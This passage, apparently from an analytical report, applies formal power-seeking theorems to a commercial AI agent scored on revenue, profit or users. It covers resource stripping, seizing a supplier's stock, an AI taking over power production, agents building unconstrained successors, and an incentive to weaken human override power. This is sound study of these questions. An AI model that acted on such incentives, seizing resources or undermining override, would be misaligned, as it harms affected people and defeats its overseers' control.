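In column order, the weights are (1, 0, 0) for revenue, (0, 0, 1) for user count and (1, −1, 0) for profit. Revenue and user count are in the same orbit because their weights are permutations of each other. That orbit also contains (0, 1, 0), which rewards the agent for spending money. Profit is in a different orbit, because no rearrangement of a 1 and two 0s produces a −1.

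The next table lists every objective in profit's orbit. For each, it gives the best lasting state for this firm and for the failing firm, which has the same revenue and users but loses money at every size.

| Weights | The agent's reward | Best state | Best state if the firm is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | Revenue minus cost | Regional | Wound Down |
| (−1, 1, 0) | Cost minus revenue | National | National |
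| (0, −1, 1) | Users minus cost | National | National |
| (0, 1, −1) | Cost minus users | Wound Down | Wound Down |
| (−1, 0, 1) | Users minus revenue | National | National |
| (1, 0, −1) | Revenue minus users | Wound Down | Wound Down |

The six objectives in the first firm's orbit split four to two in favour of trading, and those in the failing firm's orbit split three to three. Few companies would consider most of these objectives. The one in the second row rewards the agent for losing as much money as possible, and the one in the last row rewards it for having few customers who pay a lot. Users minus cost is the only alternative to profit that a company might plausibly choose, perhaps while trying to grow cheaply.

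Even that objective depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In the table, a thousand users count as much as a million dollars. If the company counted users in millions, the cost would outweigh the users in every trading state, and the agent would close the firm. All four rows that involve users would change, although the totals would still be four to two and three to three.

### Why closing is a special case

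The usual way to prove that a procedure is retargetable is to find a permutation of the features that turns what the agent can get by closing into a copy among the outcomes it can get by trading. Closing gives zero revenue, cost and users, and permuting (0, 0, 0) leaves it unchanged. It therefore has a copy among the trading outcomes only if the firm can stay open with all three at zero. Turner and Tadepalli point out the same problem with a reward whose weights are all zero, which no permutation can change.

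In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can finish with an empty inventory inside or outside the first room. Similarly, a firm might be able to stay registered but do no business, leaving its measured quantities at zero, as if it had closed. If so, staying open would never be worse than closing, whatever the weights, because the agent could always let the firm go dormant. This result only rules out a strict preference for closing, and it gives the agent no reason to grow. It also fails if a dormant firm has to pay even a filing fee, because then its cost is not zero.

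If the firm can't go dormant, a majority for trading can't hold in every orbit, because closing is strictly best with weights of (−1, −1, −1) and no permutation changes those weights. A smaller set of objectives might still pass the test. In profit's orbit, for instance, swapping the weights on revenue and users turns every row that favours closing into one that favours trading. Confirming this requires finding the best state in each row, including the row for profit.

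A quicker method is to check the signs of the weights. All three features are zero when the firm is closed and positive when it is trading. Every trading state therefore beats closing if no weight is negative and at least one is positive, and the reverse holds if no weight is positive and at least one is negative. When the signs are mixed, the answer depends on the amounts.

Revenue, user count and combinations such as revenue plus a bonus for each user have no negative weights, so they never favour closing. The signs of the weights are therefore enough to predict that an agent with one of these objectives will keep trading. Profit gives revenue a positive weight and cost a negative one, so the prediction requires comparing the two in the firm's accounts. The theorem is more useful in cases like the four cities, where the company could plausibly have favoured any of several similar features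 and needs a loan to reach most of them.

The signs of the weights are a weaker guide to which resources the agent will acquire. In *StarCraft II*, the weighted features are resources, so a positive weight gives the agent a direct reason to gather them. The same is true of user count, since users are a resource for most businesses, but not of revenue, which is a flow. Cash, servers and staff have no weight in any of the three objectives, so the agent has a reason to acquire them only if they help it get something that does.

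### Changing the target metric

A start-up might train an agent to maximize users and later train it to maximize revenue instead. If the agent's behaviour changes accordingly, is the training process retargetable, and should the company therefore expect the agent to gather resources?

Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the agent it produces. A weak training process may not be retargetable at all. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to pick up the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of item weights could have trained it to leave the first room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, explores much more of it, so it is probably far easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, partly because people want algorithms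 they can use for many tasks.

They worry less about a procedure whose input redirects only the agent's immediate actions, though they also expect it to be less useful. For example, a company might reward an agent for the wording of each email it sends, regardless of what happens next. Objectives based on revenue, profit or user count reward results and leave the agent to find the actions that produce them.

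Retargetability always concerns two particular sets of outcomes, and a change of metric may involve sets that are irrelevant to power-seeking. The subscription business could charge $10 a month and have 100 subscribers, or charge nothing and have 200. Training should produce an agent that charges if the metric is revenue, and one that gives the product away if it is user count. Swapping the weights on the two metrics therefore changes the agent's choice, but each outcome wins under only one metric, so neither has a majority. The company has learned that its training works, but not that it tends to produce agents that gather resources. It would learn more from a swap that moved the agent from a goal it could achieve with the firm's existing money to one that required a loan.

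Changing the objective from profit to revenue moves the expanding firm from Regional to National. This change removes the −1 weight on cost, so it isn't a permutation of the weights.

The theorem can still cover this change if the input is a label for the metric instead of a list of weights. Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which the input is a number from 1 to 6, and only 1 sends Pac-Man into the ghost. Five swaps of the labels then produce a majority of five to one. If the possible metrics are profit, revenue and user count, the firm goes national under two of the three. But someone has to work out the result for each metric before the theorem can give that ratio, and the ratio depends on which metrics are included. Adding profit margin, which is highest when the firm stays Small, would make the split two to two.

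## The Benson-Tilsen and Soares theorems applied to a business

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems give conditions under which an agent with one fixed objective will take resources from parts of the world that don't affect its goal. They don't show how many objectives would lead an agent to do this. A company can check whether its own business meets the conditions.

Tarsney points out that the model makes substantial assumptions about the agent's environment, so it gives only limited support to claims about a wide range of goals and situations. This matters less to a company with one goal and one market, which only needs to know whether the assumptions describe its own situation.

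### Regions, resources and final states

At each time step, every region of the model's world is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there. For a subscription business, the regions might be its customers, its server supplier, and an aquifer under its land that it can pump for free.

The agent also has a pool of resources, such as cash, data and computing power. The pool is a set in which every dollar and every server is a separate item. At each step, the agent can allocate items to regions, and the items in a region determine which actions it can take there. For example, it might need to allocate two servers to sign up another thousand customers. Each region then returns some resources, depending on its state, the agent's action and what the agent allocated. The next pool contains everything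 the regions return and everything the agent didn't allocate.

The model can also represent technology and access. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat a machine as an item that lets the agent turn some resources into others. They represent space travel by making every action in a distant region ineffective until the agent has spent the resources needed to get there. A licence to enter a foreign market would work the same way.

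The agent's utility is a sum over regions:

U = U₁(final state of region 1) + U₂(final state of region 2) + …

The agent's utility depends only on the final state, with no discounting, so a slow gain is worth as much as a fast one if both arrive before the end. Resources still in the pool at the end are worth nothing. If every state of a region gives the agent the same utility, the agent is indifferent to that region and acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

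### Free and cheap lunches

An action is null if the region returns nothing except items that the agent allocated to it, and non-null otherwise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the phrase "seizing resources" for actions that increase the agent's pool, but a non-null action can be innocent. For example, a firm takes a non-null action when it gives a supplier $5,000 and receives a server.

An action preserves resources if the region returns at least everything the agent allocated. A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is non-null. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Pumping the aquifer is a cheap lunch if the firm has to put in a pump and gets it back along with the water, and a free lunch if the firm needs no equipment.

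Buying a server is not a cheap lunch, because the $5,000 doesn't come back. Most investments aren't cheap lunches either under the formal definition, which requires every step to preserve resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend the term for actions that "pay for themselves", such as building solar panels, but building the panels uses energy before they produce any, so it doesn't meet the definition.

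The subscription business's advertising campaign has the same problem, because it loses $800 in its first month. If each step of the model is a month, that first step fails the definition. If each step is a quarter, the campaign qualifies, because the next two months' profits repay the $800 and add another $800. But the firm then has to do without the first $800 for the whole quarter, and the theorems require a cheap lunch to be compatible with the agent's strategy elsewhere, meaning that it uses only resources that the strategy leaves free.

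### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If the region contains a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy that has only null actions in the region and replaces them with the cheap lunch. Every step returns what it used, so the agent always has at least the resources it had under the original strategy. It can therefore act in the other regions exactly as it did before, and they end in the same states. The agent's utility doesn't depend on how this region ends, so its utility is unchanged and the new strategy is also optimal.

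Theorem 1 therefore shows only that taking the resources is tied for best, so the agent might still leave the region alone. To prove that it will, one would have to show at least that no plan in the region is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy. Free lunches are compatible with every strategy, so when the region offers one, the theorem applies to any objective that is indifferent to the region.

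Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent must act in a region it is indifferent to. Let u be the most utility it can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. If it could get more than u with some extra resources, and a compatible cheap lunch in this region would supply them in time, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there. This is because a strategy that takes only null actions in the region gets at most u from the others, one that uses the cheap lunch gets more than u, and the region itself adds the same utility in both cases.

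Theorem 3 extends this to a region the agent cares about. Let D be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. If the extra resources would raise the agent's utility elsewhere to more than u + D, every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in the region, because the damage there can lower the agent's utility by at most D.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically hard and will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The comparison behind Theorem 2 also works for plans that aren't cheap lunches. If some feasible plan that takes new resources from a region is better than every plan that takes none, then every optimal plan takes some of that region's resources. A firm considering an ordinary investment can make this comparison directly.

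### Adding a ledger

The number of users on the final date is part of the state of the customers' region, but a year's total revenue or profit is not part of any region's state. In the original model, the modeller therefore has to add a ledger region whose final state contains the year's total. Thorstad restates the model with utility summed over all time steps, which would count monthly revenue directly.

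The ledger can't directly record what happens in other regions, because regions affect each other only through resources. For revenue, each sale could return an invoice to the pool, and the agent could then enter the invoice in the ledger.

The same method fails for profit. If bills were also items in the pool, the agent could raise its score by never entering them. A better approach is to score the cash the agent has paid into the ledger by the end of the year. The agent can't pay in money it has spent on advertising, so this score already accounts for costs. The modeller would also have to make the agent repay any loans first, because otherwise borrowing a million dollars would raise the score as much as earning it.

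The table shows what each score depends on and when more cash would raise it.

| Score | Region that determines it | When extra cash raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Users on the final date | Customers | If the cash can win or keep users |
| Total revenue | Ledger | If the cash leads to more sales |
| Total profit | Ledger | Always, if there is time to pay it in |

All three agents are indifferent to the supplier and the aquifer, so they meet the indifference condition of Theorems 1 and 2. Whether a plan returns more resources than it uses depends on the region, not the objective. The objectives differ in whether they make the extra resources useful. For profit, any free lunch that produces cash satisfies Theorem 2, because the agent can pay the cash directly into the ledger. For revenue and user count, extra cash is useful only while the agent has something left to spend it on. Under all three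 objectives, extra data and computing power are useful only if the agent has something to use them for.

An agent rewarded for total revenue or profit is also formally indifferent to its customers, who matter to it only as a source of invoices or cash. An agent rewarded for user count does have preferences about the customers' region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect such an agent to interfere heavily in the region to satisfy those preferences. It would turn as many people as it could into subscribers, and it would have no preference between a happy subscriber and one who wants to cancel but can't find out how.

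Theorem 3 does little to predict how this agent would treat its subscribers. D is the difference between having no subscribers and having every possible subscriber, so the theorem applies only if resources taken from customers could win more users than that in other regions. But the agent might be able to sell its subscribers' data without losing any accounts. The theorem doesn't cover this case because D depends on the worst that could happen to the region, even if the plan would do no such damage.

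### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which every region contains m bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and produces a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

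Suppose the agent gives region h a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight. If at least m zeros are outside h at the start, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in h.

To see why, suppose a strategy leaves two bits in h unburned. If there is still a zero elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that zero into a 1. If there is no zero left, the agent must have burned a bit outside h, because h has not supplied enough energy to change all the zeros. It could have burned one of the two bits in h instead, and used the energy from the other to make sure the bit it saved was a 1. So the strategy wasn't optimal in either case.

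In a business version, the subscription firm could expand into three towns, each of which costs one unit of cash to enter. The firm has no cash, but it can raise a unit by selling the rights to a town, which it can then never enter, or by pumping and selling one of the aquifer's three units of water. The firm scores the agent by the number of towns served at the end. If the towns are alike, this is equivalent to scoring by users or by the final month's subscription revenue. The towns correspond to three zeros outside h, and the units of water to three burnable bits inside it.

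Without any water, the firm can serve one town by selling the rights to another. With one unit of water, it can serve two towns. The water supplies one, and selling the rights to another pays for serving the last. A second unit doesn't let the firm serve any more towns, but a third lets it serve all three.

Now suppose the company subtracts c from the score for every unit of water pumped.

| Water pumped | Towns served | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 0.6 | Score if c = 0.8 | Score if c = 1.1 |
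|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The agent pumps all three units if c is below 0.5, one unit if c is between 0.5 and 1, and none if c is above 1.

In the terms of Theorem 3, u is 1, because the firm can serve one town without the aquifer. With all the water it can serve three. D is 3c, the difference between a full aquifer and an empty one. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will pump some water if 3 > 1 + 3c, which means c is below 2/3. At c = 0.8 the theorem doesn't apply, but the agent still pumps one unit, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

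The theorem also doesn't determine how much the agent takes. At c = 0.6, the plan that satisfies the condition pumps all three units and scores 1.2, more than leaving the aquifer alone, but the optimal plan pumps only one.

### Targets and prices

The company could instead ask the agent to serve at least one town and give it no credit for more. The agent can then get the highest possible score without the aquifer, so Theorem 2 no longer applies. Theorem 1 still applies. Pumping is a free lunch, so draining the aquifer ties for best with leaving it full. In this case, any charge above zero would protect the water.

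Benson-Tilsen and Soares give another reason for caution about targets of this kind. An agent that only has to pass a threshold might do so by building a second, more powerful agent to pursue the goal, and the second agent might have no such limit.

Giving a region a positive weight doesn't necessarily protect it either. Suppose the firm already serves a small town, could enter a large one and has no cash or water. If it can, it will close its service in the small town and sell the rights to pay for entering the large one, even though it values customers in both. If there is also a medium-sized town that it doesn't yet serve, it will sell the rights to that one instead and keep the small town. The medium-sized town would be worth more than the small one if the firm served it, but it contributes nothing until the firm can afford to enter.

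Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for a region is likely to strip it of resources, but does not find this especially novel. Thorstad gives the example of caring little about coffee beans and grinding them up every morning. To show that AI agents in general are dangerous, the argument would have to cover agents that do care about people, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't explain why designers would give people a low weight. If the designers gave people a high weight, the same theorems would favour moving resources into the region where people live.

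This objection is weaker against a purely commercial objective. A company that rewards its agent only for users has given the aquifer a weight of zero, even if it never considered the aquifer. It can correct this by adding a charge, but it has to know which regions to include and how much to charge. A charge of 0.6 would reduce the pumping without stopping it.

Thorstad also suggests having the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally non-catastrophic, and ignore actions for which that probability is too low. This might prevent a disaster, but it would permit much commercial acquisition. For example, few people would consider draining the aquifer under one firm's land a catastrophe on the scale that concerns Thorstad.

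### Costs of holding resources

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on extra resources never harming the agent that has them. This is always true in the model, because the agent can leave an item in the pool indefinitely without penalty. But in a business, servers need space and power, and a firm that stores customer data has to keep it secure.

Sienicki and Sienicki define the instrumental value of an action by comparing two policies that start with different actions and then continue in the same way. Suppose the firm can either collect a dataset or not, and will carry on as before either way, without using the data. In the model, the two policies have equal value. But if storing the data costs $100 a month, collecting it reduces the year's profit by $1,200. The expense might not affect revenue or user count, unless the firm needed the money for something else.

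The modeller can't fix this by choosing different regions or actions, because the rule for updating the pool lets the agent store resources without using any up. Under the same rule, the agent can lose resources in a region only if it allocated them there. In the model, a firm that cheats its supplier can't lose its good name with customers by doing so, because the customers' next state depends only on their present state and on what the agent does in their region.

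The modeller could combine the supplier and the customers into one region, so that how the agent treats one affects the other. But then the user-count agent is no longer indifferent to the region that contains the supplier, so Theorems 1 and 2 don't apply. Theorem 3 does apply, but D again includes the whole subscriber base. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic, since the physical world has no built-in boundaries. The assumption is more plausible for an aquifer that nobody else uses than for a supplier whose other clients are also the firm's customers.

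### Trade and seizure

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking resources "by force or other means". This is their reply to some writers' argument that capable AI systems would cooperate with people because trade is useful for almost any goal. They think it reasonable to assume that trade is easier while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A machine with a decisive advantage would take whichever action got it the most resources, unless its utility function gave it a reason not to.

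A firm's agent would have more modest ways to take things, such as keeping a deposit or refusing to pay the last invoice. Suppose trading with a supplier adds $30,000 a year to the firm's profit. The firm could instead take the supplier's $100,000 of stock once, after which the supplier would close. If the agent has to choose between trading and taking at the start, it will take the stock if its objective covers three years, because trade would bring in only $90,000. Over four years trade would bring in $120,000, so the agent will trade.

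If the agent can both trade with the supplier and take the supplier's stock, it will trade until the last year and then take the stock. The model assigns no value to anything after the final state, so the agent has no reason to preserve the relationship. A real supplier might foresee this and demand payment in advance, but the supplier in the model can react only to what the agent has already done. The result would also change if a court made the firm pay for the stock.

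In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model humans and AIs that both look ahead and can each attack the other or leave it alone. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore better for each side whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

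Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue would change this, because repeated trade creates value that an attack would destroy. Promises that only transfer value are less reliable. If AIs expected people to withdraw such a promise eventually, they would again have a reason to attack.

The gains from seizure also depend on whether an attacker can take the other side's contribution by force. Grace (2023), writing on the AI Impacts blog, considers the claim that powerful AI systems wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks. Grace guesses that a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food. People can't get this work by force, since all they can do is kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs. According to Grace,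 people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, which wouldn't be a problem between AI systems and people.

The supplier's $100,000 of stock corresponds to the crumbs, and the $30,000 a year corresponds to the work. A firm has little to gain by seizing a supplier whose value lies mostly in its skills, but more to gain if the supplier has a warehouse full of goods.

The choice may also depend on which resource the agent is short of. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and that is better than people at every task, including maintaining its own servers. If it is short of computer chips, it will pay people to do the maintenance, because people don't need chips to live and doing the work itself would use up computing time. If it is short of energy, it will do the maintenance itself, because people need energy too and use it less efficiently.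 It then has a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and leave people without any. Since the goal is the same in both cases, a company that knows its agent's objective is user count would also need to know what limits the agent's growth.

If the water has an owner who can enforce a price for it, it is no longer a free lunch. Free lunches are more likely where nobody has a clear right to charge, and firms have found them in the past. *Growth at the Resource Frontier* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2026) studies innovations that make new kinds of resources usable. Property rights over such resources are often poorly defined at first. In several important historical cases, innovators took the resources because they expected extraordinary profits, and taking them led to conflict with others. These innovators were people, so this is not evidence about AI agents, but it suggests the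 aquifer example is not far-fetched.

### Imperfect agents

The model accounts for other people and firms only by assuming that the agent can predict the results of its actions in every region, including those where others are active. It also leaves out chance events, such as a pump breaking or an advertising campaign failing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a system able to maximize expected utility would have to be more or less omniscient, and that practical systems need approximations. They still think that if a perfect maximizer would find a way to strip a region of resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate one very likely would too, if it could figure out how. But the model is not suited to predicting when a particular limited agent would start doing this.

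In the example of the three towns, a limited agent could take much less water than an optimal one. Suppose the charge is 0.1 per unit of water, and the agent considers one more unit at a time, stopping when the next wouldn't raise its score. The first unit raises the score from 1 to 1.9. The second would lower it to 1.8, so the agent stops. An optimal agent pumps all three units and scores 2.7.

The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes it awkward to represent shutdown or improvements to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest treating shutdown as a state of some region after which the agent's actions have no effect. They would represent computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires the right resources. They call both solutions somewhat ad hoc. The theorems can then cover a firm's agent that buys servers to run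 itself faster, but the modeller has to specify how much faster the agent would become and what it could do with the extra turns.

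## When extra resources help every objective

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proofs work because their agent can leave extra resources unused. The same idea supports a more general argument that doesn't need regions or a count of reward functions. If a resource adds options and removes none, it can't lower the best result the agent can achieve, whatever the agent's objective.

Sienicki and Sienicki write this as an inequality. Π₁ is the set of policies open to the agent without the resource, Π₂ is the set open to it with the resource, and V(π) is the expected value of following policy π. If Π₂ includes everything in Π₁, then

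highest V(π) in Π₂ ≥ highest V(π) in Π₁

The objective, the environment and the agent's history must be the same on both sides of the comparison, and Π₁ must contain at least one policy. Every old policy must also keep its value and stay available at no extra cost.

Suppose a cloud provider gives a small firm $30,000 of free computing. The firm can ignore the gift and carry on as before, so the gift can't lower the maximum revenue, profit or number of users it could expect. The conditions fail if the firm's landlord hears of the gift and raises the rent, because the firm's old plans then earn less profit. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an extra resource may leave the maximum unchanged, and that acquiring one may take time or provoke a response.

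### Decision trees and lotteries

The inequality shows that a free resource does no harm, but an agent might still have no use for it. Tarsney gives conditions under which every agent with a real preference would want the larger set of options.

In Tarsney's decision trees, the agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others, with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each of its choices, which can include choosing at random, and so gives each outcome a probability. This list of probabilities is called a lottery. The agent's options at any point in the tree are the lotteries it can still bring about, and for an agent that maximizes expected utility, the value of that point is the expected utility of the best one.

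Suppose the firm from the earlier example can end up Regional, National or Closed. With its present money, the agent can give any one outcome a 50% chance and each of the others 25%. With more money, it can raise the chosen outcome to 80% and cut the others to 10% each. It can also choose between these lotteries at random. The table uses the firm's earlier figures.

| Measure | Outcome the agent aims for | Expected result now | Expected result with more money |
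|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | National | $11.25 million | $16.5 million |
| Profit | Regional | $125,000 | $290,000 |
| User count | National | 112,500 | 165,000 |
| Profit of the failing firm | Closed | −$175,000 | −$70,000 |

All four agents do better with the money, including the one that wants to close the failing firm. It might use the money to buy the firm out of a lease.

This is a case of what Tarsney calls interiority. Each lottery over three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The lotteries available to the agent now fill a small triangle strictly inside the larger one it could reach with more money, so the extra money expands its options in every direction.

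Proposition 2 shows that any agent that isn't indifferent among all the outcomes strictly prefers such an expansion. The agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set lies inside the larger set, so the agent could move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger set. The new lottery has higher expected utility, so the larger set is worth more to the agent.

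The proof applies to each objective separately and doesn't assume the objective is random or typical, so it covers revenue, profit and user count whenever the possible outcomes differ on that measure. Tarsney suggests money, energy and computing power as resources that might expand an agent's options in this way, but says that treating them as useful for any end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

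### Four ways to compare power

Interiority is one of four relations that Tarsney uses to compare the power an agent has in two situations. For each relation, Tarsney asks which situation an agent with randomly generated goals would choose. The answer must hold for every probability distribution over goals that meets the model's conditions of ignorance.

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | Choice of a random agent | Choice under a known objective |
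|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery in B and at least one more | More likely A | A, or a tie |
| Interiority | A expands B's lotteries in every direction | A, with probability 1 | A, unless all outcomes are equally good |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries and at least one more | At least as likely A | Could be either |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's | More likely A | Could be either |

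Proposition 1 applies when one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus extra ones. The larger set is never worse, and for any extra lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller set. Under Tarsney's conditions, those functions have positive probability, so a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set.

An agent with a known objective may gain nothing from extra resources. Suppose the firm receives a grant that it can spend only on national expansion. The grant adds a lottery with an 80% chance of National and a 10% chance of each other outcome. An agent rewarded for revenue or users benefits as much as it would from unrestricted money. The new lottery has an expected profit of −$200,000, so an agent rewarded for profit ignores it and still expects $125,000.

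The other two relations allow outcomes to be relabelled, as in the permutations of Turner and colleagues' theorems. Proposition 3 shows that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power by permuted inclusion, but it need not be more likely. In Tarsney's counterexample, one branch leads to a single lottery, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The other branch offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second branch has more power, since swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first branch's lottery into one of the second branch's two. But an agent takes the first branch if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and the second if it prefers outcome 2. These preferences are equally likely, so a random agent is equally likely to take either branch. If outcome 1 is Regional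 and outcome 2 is National, an agent rewarded for profit takes the first branch and an agent rewarded for revenue takes the second.

Proposition 4 shows that permuted interiority restores the majority, but this still guarantees nothing about a particular agent. Suppose the firm can choose a fixed plan with an 80% chance of National or a flexible plan with about an 80% chance of Regional. The agent can adjust the flexible plan's probabilities slightly in any direction. The flexible plan has more power, but an agent rewarded for revenue takes the fixed one. A company that knows its agent's objective can therefore rely on the first two relations but not on the last two.

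### Gallow's charge of triviality

Gallow argues that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is valuable by definition. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also valuable in this sense if getting them requires no sacrifice, but nobody concludes that advanced AI systems will seek them.

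Defining power as having a larger menu of options avoids the tautology, but Gallow points out that larger menus can have drawbacks. They take longer to consider, and having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. An agent could reasonably prefer a short menu that someone else has selected.

Tarsney accepts that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but gives two reasons why they still matter. The first is that if an agent strictly prefers a larger set of options, it will give something up or take some risk to get it. Suppose the firm's agent can gamble for the extra money, and losing means immediate closure with no revenue, profit or users. An agent maximizing revenue or user count will accept up to about a 32% chance of closure. An agent maximizing profit will accept up to about 57%, because winning adds $165,000 to expected profit and losing forfeits only $125,000.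 A profit objective therefore doesn't always make an agent more cautious.

Tarsney's second reason is that the results cover several more specific goals. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers at least as many options. Free information also leaves an agent with at least as many options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. A firm that receives a free market survey can still launch the product it had already planned. The statistician I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem, that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximizer.

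Gathering information almost always uses some resources, and Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney defends the results as useful idealizations, like theorems about games that repeat forever. This seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but to predict what a firm's agent will do, we mainly need to know what it would have to give up for more information or options.

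### Biases from random desires

Gallow's own results start from an agent called Sia, whose desires are random. Sia is not expected to want any possible world more than another, and learning how much Sia wants one world gives no information about how much Sia wants the others. In any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two given acts.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. Gallow shows that if Sia's random desires follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. The expected utility of an unpredictable act averages over many worlds, so it tends to be middling, while a predictable act is more likely to be the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. With random desires, each of three acts always has at least a 25%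 chance of being best.

The bias towards keeping options open appears when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize on each of the following days. Waiting is very likely to be best, because today's prize has to beat all the others. This bias doesn't always favour survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can stay safe and stop playing, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Since playing can lead to more choices, a Sia with normally distributed desires may be much more likely to play.

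Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, summarizes Gallow's findings as biases, not guarantees. Clark argues that people's power to override an agent gives it an incentive to weaken that power, but concedes that we can't make a prediction from an incentive's direction without knowing its size.

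Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow mostly considers "grand-world" decisions, in which an outcome's description includes the agent's choices, which the agent may care about. Going Regional with a grant is then a different outcome from going Regional without one. The two situations have no lotteries in common, so neither situation's set of lotteries can include the other's.

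Revenue, profit and user-count objectives avoid this difficulty because each scores an outcome by a single number. A year with $5 million in revenue scores the same whether or not the firm accepted a grant. If the firm borrows instead, the interest may reduce its profit, but that is a cost of getting the money, not a preference about how the firm got it. The argument from inclusion is therefore stronger for a commercial agent than for Sia.

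### Options that can't be ranked

Most business decisions involve giving up one option to get another, so a single scale that ranked every situation by power would be useful. Tarsney considers one natural measure, which is the average, across all sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give each set. Proposition 5 rules out any complete ranking under which random agents always tend to choose the situation with more power, unless more is known about how their goals arise.

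Applied to the firm, Tarsney's proof compares two contracts. Insurance lets the agent rule out one of the three outcomes, leaving the other two with a 50% chance each. A campaign lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 60%, leaving the other two at 20% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the insurance, which guarantees an acceptable result, while the campaign gives it only an 80% chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the campaign, which gives it a 60% chance of that outcome instead of 50%. Most random agents could be of the first kind or of the second, so no single ranking of the contracts predicts what most of them would choose in both cases.

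| Measure | Best result with insurance | Best result with campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12.5 million | $13 million |
| Profit | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| User count | 125,000 | 130,000 |

On the averaging scale, the insurance scores 0.69 for power and the campaign 0.65. An agent rewarded for profit chooses the insurance, which rules out National. Agents rewarded for revenue or users choose the campaign. The company can predict all three choices from the firm's figures, but not from how much power each contract provides.

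The difficulty shrinks if one option offers near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximizer would prefer another situation. In the example, it would guarantee $20 million in revenue, $400,000 in profit or 200,000 users, depending on the objective. Slightly reducing the agent's control reduces the value only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects most such agents to find it tempting unless their prospects are already very good or pursuing it has very large downsides.

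Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power usually involves great risks. In that world, the results may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do. An ordinary firm is much closer to this second case. A rival can match its prices, and expanding in one market may leave the firm without the money to enter another.

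An agent can have power without leaving others with less. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering pizza would all accept whatever topping any of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. But power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, as when two firms each want the same customers to use only their service.

### Turnpikes

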